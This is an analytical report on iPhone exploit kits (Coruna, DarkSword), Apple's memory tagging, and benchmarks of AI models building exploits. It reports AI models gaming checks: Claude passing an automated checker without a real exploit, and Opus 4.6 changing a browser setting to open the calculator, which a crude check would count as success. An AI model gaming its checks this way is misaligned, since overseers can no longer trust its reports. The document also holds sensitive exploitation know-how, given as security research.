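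An attacker who could find out the tags would not have to guess them. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* notes that researchers have bypassed tagging on Google's Pixel phones by observing instructions that the processor carries out in advance. Apple says that tags cannot affect this advance execution on its own chips. It could not completely close an older leak of the same kind, Spectre variant 1, but made it much less useful. Attackers would now typically need 25 or more suitable stretches of code for a good chance of exploiting the leak, unless one stretch happened to be connected with the flaw they were using. SPTM also protects the phone's stored tags, even from an attacker who controls the kernel.

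Arm published its first tagging design in 2019, mainly as a tool for finding bugs. Apple judged it too weak for defence and worked with Arm on a revision. The original let the processor report a mismatch after a delay, during which an attack could continue. Apple's phones always check immediately. The original also left some memory untagged and unchecked, including many of a program's settings. The revised design blocks attempts to reach that memory using a pointer to tagged memory.

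Checking tags slows the phone, so Apple uses them only where separation by type cannot help. The memory allocators can separate types only in units of 16 kilobytes. Tags protect the smaller blocks inside those units, including blocks of the same type, so they cover much of what kalloc_type left unprotected.

### Apple's tests of MIE and the limits it admits

Apple had its own team of attackers work against MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper and later on prototype phones. The team took exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones and tried to make them work again. It also tried newer flaws that seemed most likely to survive MIE. Apple published a chart showing the steps at which MIE stops each of six real chains. The team could not rebuild any of the chains, even by replacing the blocked flaws with others.

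This is good evidence that existing chains will not carry over to phones with MIE, but weaker evidence about attackers who design a chain for those phones from the start. Apple tested its own product, and outsiders can't check its account of the newer flaws in much detail.

Apple acknowledges that MIE does not stop every attack. The processor does not detect an overflow that stays inside a single block, because the whole block has the same tag. Apple calls such flaws extremely rare and says even fewer would support a full chain. It also found a few other kinds of memory corruption that still worked, though too unreliably to be of much use. MIE defends against memory corruption, so it does little about logic errors, such as a service that fails to check a permission.

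MIE also doesn't cover every app by default. It protects the kernel and more than 70 of Apple's own processes, but developers of other apps, including messaging apps that strangers can send data to, have to turn on memory tagging themselves.

By May 2026, the security firm Calif had built a kernel exploit that works on a Mac with MIE switched on. According to Calif, Apple's research found that MIE disrupts both Coruna and DarkSword. Neither kit encountered MIE in real attacks, because the first iPhones with MIE shipped with iOS 26 and both kits work only on earlier versions.

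The first iPhones with memory tagging were the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, released in September 2025. Apple says tagging requires an A19 processor or later. Older iPhones can't gain it through an update because their chips don't support it, but they do separate memory by type.

### Coruna: from a surveillance customer to thieves

Google Threat Intelligence Group first captured parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it against chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhone users from one region. By the end of the year, a financially motivated group operating from China had put it on many fake websites, mostly about finance. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited them, regardless of location, and installed software that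 searched for cryptocurrency wallets.

This last group had left a debugging version of the kit online, and it revealed the developers' own names for the exploits. The code also contained detailed documentation in fluent English. The kit identified each phone's model and iOS version before choosing its exploits, and stopped if the owner was browsing privately or had switched on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables some features to make attacks harder.

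The developers had kept the kit working by replacing exploits as Apple fixed the flaws they used. Its five browser exploits cover consecutive ranges of iOS versions, each ending just before the release in which Apple fixed the flaw. Kaspersky's *Coruna* found that the kernel exploits all came from the same source code and differed only in the flaw they used. One was an updated version of an exploit from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky had discovered in 2023. The shared code fits Apple's argument about late defences, because once the developers could read and write kernel memory, they could reuse the same code whatever the flaw.

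Who made the kit is less certain. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes an assessment given to *WIRED* that Coruna cost millions of dollars to develop and resembles tools that others have attributed to the US government. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduces their account, says L3Harris did not respond to a request for comment.

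Nobody has publicly explained how the kit got from its first user to the others. Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that Peter Williams, a former Trenchant employee, has pleaded guilty to selling at least eight of the company's exploits to a Russian broker. His case shows one way such tools can leak, but does not establish that Coruna was among the exploits he sold. Google says only that the kit's spread suggests an active market in second-hand exploits.

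Outsiders could then get the code too, because some of the websites distributing Coruna were still working when Google published their addresses. Kaspersky used them to download and decrypt every component, and others could have done the same.

iVerify called Coruna the first mass exploitation of iPhones that anyone had observed in public, according to SecurityWeek. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, who work there, do mention one earlier exception, an attack on Uyghurs discovered in 2019. When Apple introduced MIE, it wrote that there had never been a successful, widespread malware attack on the iPhone. Within a few months, criminals were using Coruna against anyone who visited the wrong website.

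### DarkSword: sold to several users, then posted online

Several attackers used DarkSword at about the same time. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it from November 2025 on a fake Snapchat website aimed at people in Saudi Arabia, and in attacks in Turkey linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. Another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January 2026. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna in Ukraine also adopted DarkSword and was still using it there in March.

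Building the chain took expertise in several parts of iOS, but some of these users seem to have used it without understanding it. At one point, the operators of the Snapchat site sent the exploit for iOS 18.7 to every phone, whatever version the phone was running. A comment in the Russian group's code shows that whoever wrote it didn't know whether the kit still needed one of its settings.

Attackers had used three of the six flaws before Apple fixed them. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six by the release of iOS 26.3. Google's publication on 18 March 2026 therefore put only outdated phones at risk. iVerify estimated that about 270 million devices were vulnerable, according to Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk*.

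About a week later, someone posted a newer version of the kit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global* cites a TechCrunch report that this version "will work out of the box", and adds that the leaker had apparently captured the attack. JavaScript would have made that easier, since it normally reaches the phone as text that people can read. The Russian group's copy of the spyware included the developers' comments.

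Pazukhin and Avraham (2026), in *Three lessons from DarkSword*, note that outsiders almost never see the full source code of a working exploit kit. Apple's patches had already made the flaws useless against updated phones, but the code shows the techniques its developers used to turn those flaws into control of a phone. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, in *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*, expect them to outlast the flaws, and argue that keeping the techniques secret had held back AI models as well as people.

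## Why a single prompt struggles with a chain

"A single prompt" can mean a question that a model answers once, or an instruction that starts it working for hours with tools. The two can achieve such different results that success with one is poor evidence about the other.

### Three ways of using a model

With a one-shot prompt, the model gets one question and gives one reply, with no tools and no second try. That can be enough to find a flaw. In 2025, the security researcher Heelan described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* finding an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code using OpenAI's o3 model, without tools or supporting software. Finding a flaw like this mostly means reading code, and someone can check the answer afterwards. Building an exploit takes much more trial and error.

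An agent run from one instruction also starts with a single message, but the model then works alone, often for hours. The model relies on a harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its progress and checks its results. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple harness at Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected vulnerabilities, and used a debugger when needed.

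The instruction was short, but Anthropic started many copies of the model, each on a different file, and had a final copy review the reports. About a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

In expert-guided work, a specialist chooses directions and corrects the model along the way. A job that needs an expert with one model may not need one with the next. Carlini and colleagues report that an outside company had to guide Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview found and exploited the same flaw within several hours of the initial request, with no further help.

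### What one reply has to get right in advance

People who write exploits learn much of what they need by running unfinished versions. The Dolby exploit, for example, needed a new method of running code after SELinux blocked the usual ones. A model that replies only once would have had to foresee the block and choose the new method from the start.

An exploit can find randomized addresses while it runs. It is harder to get the facts its author needs before writing it, such as what lies next to the overflowing memory or which requests the sandbox actually allows. Some of these facts are in the source code, but others depend on how one version of the software behaves on one device, and a later stage may depend on exactly what an earlier one changed.

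In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) recorded how long this learning takes. They gave AI models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch for each. A model could take up to 300 turns, each with some thinking and one action, whereas a one-shot prompt allows one turn and no actions. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically gained its first limited powers within about 40 turns, could read and write memory inside V8's own sandbox by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. These steps cover only the first stage of a browser chain.

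A failed attempt can also be hard to interpret. A crash may mean that an address was wrong, the exploit missed the brief moment when the flaw could be exploited, or memory was arranged differently than the author assumed. Developers use debugging tools to tell these causes apart. In *Aftershock*, the agents built their Android exploits on virtual phones where they had full administrator access. They could watch the kernel's internal state and even pause the kernel at a convenient moment.

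The finished exploit had to work as an ordinary app without any of these aids, and many runs failed at that point. The agents triggered 38 flaws but failed to produce a verified exploit for 21 of them. In 16 of those cases, they ran out of their $1,250 budget, usually after building some of the primitives they needed. One agent had a program that took over the virtual phone when started from a debugging shell. When the agent repackaged it as an app, the memory layout changed and the exploit stopped working.

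Without the debugger, an exploit also needs its own way to tell whether a step has worked. All 17 successful exploits had such checks. In one, winning a race against the kernel made the kernel log a warning that apps aren't allowed to read. Writing the warning slowed a request from about one millisecond to ten, so the exploit timed the request to tell whether it had won.

Much of a phone's software is closed, which makes it slower to learn how it works. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from closed programs and then look for flaws, checking against the original program. They found several kinds of flaws this way, including firmware flaws that let them gain full control of smartphones. Closed code therefore adds work and another source of mistakes, but a capable agent can still find flaws in it.

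Software can reset a virtual phone in moments, but a person also has to reinstall the system on a physical one, so *Aftershock* tested only nine of its 17 exploits on actual Pixels. One exploit that had worked ten times out of ten on a virtual phone worked on a Pixel 10 but failed on a Pixel 9 because the timing was different.

An earlier paper, *Breaking Android with AI* (2025), reported that AI-written scripts failed at kernel exploits on all four Android set-ups tested, and attributed the failures to the emulator. The emulator had no bootloader or recovery partitions, which explains the failed attempts to unlock a bootloader better than it explains the failed kernel exploits. The result is weak evidence about what a model could do on a real phone.

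### What retries and checks are worth

Suppose a chain has four stages, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. The chance that a one-shot reply gets all four right is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Asking five times gives only a 27.6% chance that at least one complete pass succeeds, because each pass fails with probability 0.9375 and 1 − 0.9375⁵ ≈ 0.276.

Suppose an agent can test each stage before moving on and try it up to five times. It gets through a given stage with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, and through all four with probability 0.96875⁴, or 88.1%. It still makes at most 20 stage attempts. The agent does better because it keeps the stages that work instead of restarting the whole chain after a failure.

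| Way of working | Most stage attempts | Chance of a complete chain |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through four stages | 4 | 6.25% |
| Five complete passes | 20 | 27.6% |
| Up to five tries per stage, with a reliable check | 20 | 88.1% |
| The same, but the check accepts one failed try in five | 20 | 46.3% |

The last row shows how much depends on the check. If the check sometimes accepts a stage that doesn't work, the agent builds the later stages on a mistake. Models do find ways to pass a check without doing the job. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, had to strengthen their automatic checker several times after Claude got past it without a real exploit. In *ExploitBench*, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses that could work only with one arrangement of memory. The grader rearranged memory between rounds, so these submissions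 earned nothing.

The 88.1% figure also depends on each try being independent of the last. Suppose instead that each stage has a 50% chance of being one the model can always solve, and is otherwise one it can never solve. The model still has a 50% chance of passing each stage on its first try, but retries don't help, so the chance of completing the chain falls back to 6.25%.

Real attempts fall between these extremes. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 about 350 chances to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with a variety of hints, and its overall plan stayed much the same. The model settled on the same general approach in a separate project, according to calysteon's *Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research*. Different hints or a different model may therefore add more than another identical run.

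Lee and Brumley's figures also suggest that some flaws suited Mythos Preview and others didn't, so success on one attempt at a flaw made success on the next more likely. In three attempts per flaw, the model fully exploited 18 of the 41 at least once. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, that chance would have been about 17.5%, and the model would have succeeded only once on about four in five of the flaws it solved. The median for those flaws was two successes out of three.

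The stages also depend on one another. A clean, repeatable primitive makes the later stages easier, but one that damages nearby memory can ruin one of them. In *Aftershock*, one agent's app gained full control of the kernel and switched off its protections, but the damage it had done along the way made later requests hang, and the agent's budget ran out before it could finish.

### One try on the victim's phone

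An agent can make all these attempts in private, on its own copy of the software, but an attacker may have only one chance on the victim's phone. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that buyers care so much about stability because real exploits may get "just one attempt".

Each stage of a chain has to be more reliable than the chain as a whole. The 17 *Aftershock* exploits had a median success rate of 90%, and each covered only the step from an app to the kernel. A chain of four stages that each worked 90% of the time would work only 66% of the time. For the whole chain to work 90% of the time, each stage would have to work about 97.4% of the time.

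Extra effort doesn't always produce that reliability. In *Aftershock*, agents tried to improve five of the weaker exploits. One went from four successes in ten to ten in ten for less than $8. Another stayed at three in ten after more than $300 of work, because background activity in the phone kept disturbing its timing.

The consequences of a failed exploit matter as much as its success rate. An attacker could resend the Dolby message if it failed, but a failed kernel exploit often restarts the whole phone.

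Heelan argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that this difference affects which parts of an attack AI will automate first. An agent can search for an exploit at scale if it has somewhere to experiment and a fast, accurate way to check results without a human. Exploit development suits this approach well because a test can confirm that the exploit did something the target should have prevented. Breaking into a live system and staying there suits it less well because one wrong action can end the attempt.

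Heelan tested the first half of this argument in January 2026 on a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced more than 40 exploits for six sets of defences and goals. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 counting the other agents in parallel. Chrome's engine has at least ten times as much code as QuickJS, and Heelan warns that success on QuickJS doesn't guarantee success on larger targets.

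### How much help one exploit needed

In April 2026, a researcher at the security company Hacktron published a detailed account of expert-guided work with Claude Opus 4.6 on Chrome's V8 engine. The target was the copy of Chrome built into the chat application Discord. Discord was using Chrome 138, which was nine major versions out of date, and ran its main window without the browser's process sandbox. An attack therefore needed only two flaws, one to corrupt memory inside V8 and one to escape V8's own sandbox, which confines that corruption to a limited region.

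| What the work took | Amount |
|---|---|
| Time | About a week, over 22 sessions |
| Failed approaches | 27 |
| Requests to the models | 1,765 |
| Tokens, the pieces of text that models process | 2.3 billion |
| Charges for using the models | $2,283 |
| The researcher's attention | About 20 hours |

Hacktron values the researcher's time at about $4,000, bringing the total to $6,283. The researcher spent roughly one hour for every 88 requests, so the model did most of the individual steps. The researcher mainly kept the model from wasting steps.

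Claude used most of the tokens looking for a suitable flaw. It kept choosing unproductive ones until the researcher pointed it to an easier flaw, which Claude had already looked at without realising it was easier. This flaw had no public exploit, but Claude used the record of the fix to turn it into out-of-bounds memory reads and writes in about a day. The researcher also chose the second flaw, an already disclosed way out of V8's sandbox.

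The researcher never used the debugger or explained how V8 works, and so calls this role "purely operational", which seems too modest. The researcher knew how to exploit one of the flaws that Claude had failed to exploit, and could recognise when a session was not making progress. When Claude got stuck on something unfamiliar, the researcher had to study that part of the problem, find the mistake and give specific directions. Someone without that background would probably have needed far more than 20 hours, or given up.

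Claude failed for the same reasons that long tasks are difficult. It guessed how memory was arranged when it could have checked. In long conversations, it lost track of what it had tried and repeated approaches that had already failed. Once stuck, it rarely recovered by itself. At one point it changed a setting so that the page could start other programs directly, then used that to open the calculator. Opening the calculator is the usual sign that an exploit has worked, so a crude automatic check would have counted this as a success.

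The finished exploit took control of a browser process in a testing build of Chrome 138 on a Mac. Using it against Discord users would have required another flaw to place the code on Discord's website. The exploit also did not have to get past a process sandbox or the kernel, whereas a phone chain usually has to get past both. The researcher thought exploits for applications with the sandbox switched on were possible in theory, but had run out of patience guiding the model.

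### Is the harness the missing piece?

The Hacktron researcher thought the harness was one of the hardest parts of the experiment to get right. Security engineer Niels Provos goes further in an August 2026 article for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, arguing that abilities people attribute to the most advanced models come partly from the harness around them.

His own harness addresses the forgetting that troubled Hacktron. A coordinating agent works from a running journal and passes tasks to specialised agents, but doesn't read the target's code itself. Each agent starts with an empty memory and reads what it needs from saved files. When an agent finds a possible flaw, it first tests it on a small piece of the program, and moves to the complete system only when necessary.

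Anthropic had presented a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw as a leading example of what Mythos Preview could find. Provos himself had added the faulty code in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, identified the same flaw using his harness. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 later found an unknown flaw that had been in a widely used software library for 18 years. Each investigation with Claude models costs $30 to $150, which is cheap enough to repeat often.

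The OpenBSD test was easier than Anthropic's, though, because Provos knew where the flaw was and directed the harness to that code. He also needed a stronger model and some manual steering to confirm it. More importantly, his article is about finding and confirming flaws. To learn how serious the 18-year-old flaw was, he switched to a stronger model and guided it by hand. The model showed that an attacker could get around address randomization, but its safeguards stopped it before it built a working exploit. Provos accepts that the quality of the model still limits what a harness can do, and a smaller model he tried could not run his system at all.

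Lee and Brumley tested the harness's effect more directly by changing it while keeping the flaws the same. One version reminded the model to submit its work, warned it when its turns were running low, and asked it to continue if it stopped early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained limited powers inside V8 on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws, down from 18.

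In Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw completely, up from none, at about a fifth of the cost per run. That saving would matter to anyone making thousands of attempts. But one more flaw is a small gain in ability compared with the 18 that Mythos Preview exploited using the plain harness.

However, even the plain harness let every model run code, use a debugger and have its work graded, so Lee and Brumley compared a basic harness with better ones and didn't test models without a harness. Tools and a trustworthy check seem close to essential for building a chain. Once a model has them, further improvements to the harness appear to affect the model's cost and consistency more than how far it can get.

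### How much depends on the model

The clearest comparisons between models come from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox test with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Ben Asher and colleagues had also tried five other Claude models, and none had succeeded. The test used a stripped-down version of Firefox's engine without the browser's sandbox, so these were single exploits, not full chains.

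Anthropic was testing its own products, but Lee and Brumley found a similar gap between Mythos Preview and models from several companies. Anthropic ran the Claude models for that study too, and the researchers then verified the results and transcripts.

The Firefox result also helps explain what Hacktron's specialist contributed in 20 hours. Working alone on Firefox, Opus 4.6 almost never built an exploit, even with a checker and hundreds of tries. It built one for a different engine in a week, with a specialist choosing the flaws and ending bad sessions. The specialist supplied judgement that the model lacked, and a more capable model needs less of that help.

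Extra time may help a weak model less than a strong one. Lee and Brumley found that the publicly available models often stalled before using all their turns, which suggests that they had no useful approaches left to try. The *Aftershock* agents used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of their failed attempts ran out of money with part of the exploit working. The two studies set different tasks and limits, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a pattern in which extra computing helps most once a model can already make steady progress.

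### Are the missing techniques secret?

Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki's argument that secrecy has held back AI models applies mainly to iPhones. Much of the code an attacker needs to study is public, including WebKit and the iOS kernel, and people can decompile the rest, so AI can help find flaws. But the methods for turning those flaws into a chain belong to a few companies and government contractors. Many of the flaws that the Coruna and DarkSword kits use had no public exploit until the kits leaked, even years after Apple fixed them.

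*Aftershock* gives this idea some indirect support. Ten of its 38 flaws already had published exploits, though the agents had no web access to look them up. The agents exploited seven of those ten, and ten of the other 28. The models may have learned useful techniques from published work, or people may publish exploits mostly for the easier flaws. The numbers are too small to separate the two explanations. The researchers suspect that the agents didn't know some ways of exploiting races, since people had already exploited three of the flaws the agents failed on.

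A model can sometimes work without a published method. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw for which the known exploits depended on chance. Lee and the developer of one of those exploits had discussed a more reliable approach but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview made that approach work with no public description to follow. The *Aftershock* agents also used two strategies and three techniques that the researchers could not find in earlier work.

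These examples come from Chrome and Android, where a model can build on plenty of public research. They weaken the claim that secrecy explains the whole difficulty, but they don't show how much secrecy matters on iOS. The leaks allow a better test, because if secret techniques were the main obstacle, models trained on the leaked code should improve more on iPhones than on other targets of similar difficulty. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki expect the leaks to help, but they don't report such a comparison.

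## What controlled tests show about AI building exploits

In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox for unknown flaws, then tested whether the model could exploit them. It was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Later tests used more flaws and stronger models, and the gap has narrowed considerably.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Claude found the first vulnerability, a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, within 20 minutes. While the researchers were checking and reporting it, Claude found 50 more inputs that caused crashes.

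The researchers then gave Claude the flaws and asked for exploits. An exploit counted only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine, which a web page should never be able to do. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits. Finding a flaw had cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one. Ben Asher and colleagues call the two exploits crude because the test environment lacked some of Firefox's defences.

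When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits in 181 attempts and gained control of a register in 29 more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it had five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, so it succeeded in 72.4% of 250 attempts. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.8%.

Almost all the successful attempts used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full code execution fell to 4.4%, although Mythos Preview still got at least partway in 85.2% of attempts. The 181 exploits mostly measure how reliably the model could exploit two flaws that suited it, and are weak evidence of how well it can exploit others. But the attempts started from 50 different groups of crashes, so in most of the successful ones the model must have switched to a better flaw than the one it started with. In the Discord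 project, Hacktron's specialist had to make that choice for Opus 4.6. The choice matters a lot because an attacker with many crashes needs only one good one.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether the models could find flaws themselves. They ran each model once from each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused more than 250 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two. It also took complete control of which instructions ran next in ten fully updated programs, which is less than 2% of its crashes. More runs at each entry point might have raised that share, but the model got no further than a basic crash with most of the flaws it found.

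### Sixteen steps in Chrome's V8 engine

ExploitBench, the V8 test by Lee and Brumley, divides the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers to show where a model gets stuck, which a count of finished exploits can't do. In the lowest tier, the model only has to make V8 run the faulty code, which is easy because the model has the patch. In the second, it has to trigger the flaw, so that the vulnerable version of V8 behaves differently from the fixed one. The third tier covers reading and writing memory inside V8's sandbox, and the fourth covers doing so anywhere in the process and finding where its code is loaded. In the top tier, the model redirects the processor and runs code of its choice.

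A program checks each capability without a human or AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the checker puts a random number there, which the exploit must retrieve. To prove that it can run its own code, the exploit must rename V8's main thread to a random string, which JavaScript cannot do. A model can submit work as often as it likes, but the feedback shows only which capabilities it has demonstrated.

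The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts, without encouragement.

| What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained powers inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained powers beyond that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
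| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 triggered most of the flaws but turned none into a complete exploit. On about half of the flaws they triggered, they got no further. On nearly all the rest, they gained capabilities inside V8's sandbox but could not escape it. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no such boundary, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it escaped the sandbox, 18 of which it turned into complete exploits. On another 14, it gained capabilities inside the sandbox but did not escape.

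The other models' results also depended more on the type of flaw. They made most progress on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, where the relevant code is small and self-contained. None of them gained any powers from flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. To exploit those, a model has to work out how several rounds of optimisation interact and when each happens. Mythos Preview's 18 successes were on six WebAssembly flaws, three compiler flaws and nine from an older, mixed group.

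Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each. Three attempts at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for every flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 in use at the time. The comparison is loose because the bounty requires an attack on Google's own servers, but it suggests that Mythos Preview could already do this part of the job for less than Google was willing to pay.

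### What encouragement changed

The reminders in ExploitBench's second version contained no technical advice, so any improvement would mean the model could do more than it did from a single instruction.

Reminders had a small effect on Mythos Preview. With them, it got beyond V8's sandbox on 27 flaws, up from 21, but ran its own code on 16, down from 18. Its average score rose from 9.55 capabilities to 9.90, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, while the cost of an attempt rose by almost half. Cheng and colleagues count 21 flaws on which it ran its own code in at least one version of the test, so it must have exploited 13 in both versions, five only without reminders and three only with them. Differences that small could easily be chance, and the combined total is higher partly because it covers six attempts per flaw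 instead of three.

Reminders to keep going help most when a model stops before it has run out of things to try. GPT-5.5 seems to have stopped early, since its results inside the sandbox improved a good deal with reminders. Opus 4.7 stayed at 12 flaws there, so it had probably run out of things to try.

So a capable agent can complete this stage from one opening instruction. But that instruction gave the model a lot of help, including the patch, a description of the flaw, a guide to the checker and a direction not to give up.

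### What defences do to the success rate

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader but simpler test, built from 898 patched flaws: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to run unauthorized code and use it to fetch a secret from a protected location. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

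In the baseline test, with the main defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview fetched the secret 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times, but in many of those runs they used a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few runs, it judged the assigned flaw unusable and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues exclude these runs to keep the comparison between models fair. A real attacker could use any flaw that worked, so the higher counts may be the better guide to risk.

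The researchers then retested every flaw a model had exploited with the defences on, including address randomization, V8's sandbox and limits on which parts of the kernel an ordinary program can reach. Each cell shows the successes before and after they turned the defences on.

| Target | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 | 38 → 2 |
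| V8 (185) | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 | 15 → 0 |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 1 → 1 |
| Total (898) | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 | 54 → 3 |

Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 17.5%. The other four models, including Opus 4.6, kept none. Some of this drop is probably chance, since a model that succeeds once often fails on a second try under the same conditions. But the drop is so large that most of it must come from the defences.

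One of GPT-5.4's exploits started from a five-line script that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and produced a harmless error message in the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out that the same bug could make the normal version read past the end of an object, and turned that into full code execution. With the defences on, the exploit failed because the agent could no longer work out reliable addresses and V8's sandbox blocked its forged objects. The agents that got past address randomization sometimes overwrote only the last part of a pointer and guessed the rest, much as Project Zero's specialist did with the Dolby decoder.

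Extra time helped the stronger model, Mythos Preview. When Anthropic gave two models up to six hours for each flaw, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, so the baseline result understates what it can do.

All these results come from models without their usual safety filters. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of runs. In the other runs, the model never got beyond preliminary investigation.

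### Whether the Mythos results were overstated

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as dangerous enough to justify a programme costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security tests, and that its release had caused no catastrophe. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. It concluded that the jump in exploit building was real and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It was much less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws, because reports of new vulnerabilities had risen sharply under Anthropic's programme, but so had spending on the search.

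The two benchmarks help explain why people disagreed about GPT-5.5. On V8 flaws with the defences off, Mythos Preview leads by only 38 to 27 in ExploitGym. With them on, it leads by 17 to 3, close to the pattern in ExploitBench, where V8's sandbox is always on. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel in both settings. Mythos Preview's advantage was largest against a well-defended browser engine. This matters for phones because an attacker who comes in through a web page meets such an engine first.

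With V8's sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym. ExploitBench supplies the patch and allows three attempts. ExploitGym also includes many crashes found by automated testing, some of which may be impossible to exploit. Success rates on both benchmarks depend heavily on which flaws their makers chose.

### Scores for newer models

Later models have surpassed Mythos Preview. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives scores for several of them. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists another ExploitBench score, for Claude Fable 5.

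| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not listed | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |
| Mythos Preview (original tests) | 60% | 17.5% |

The percentage on ExploitBench's public leaderboard is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates, according to Epoch AI, so it can be higher than the share of flaws the model fully exploits. Mythos Preview scored 60% but built full exploits for 44% of the flaws. A model can score 100% only by exploiting every flaw to run its own code.

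The scores in the ExploitGym column come from tests run under different conditions. The original tests stopped after two hours, but OpenAI allowed Astra and Sol to run for more than six. Test conditions can affect a score as much as a new generation of model does. GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the flaws in the original test, but TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports 25.95% for the same model in June. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved security workers, scored 39.5%.

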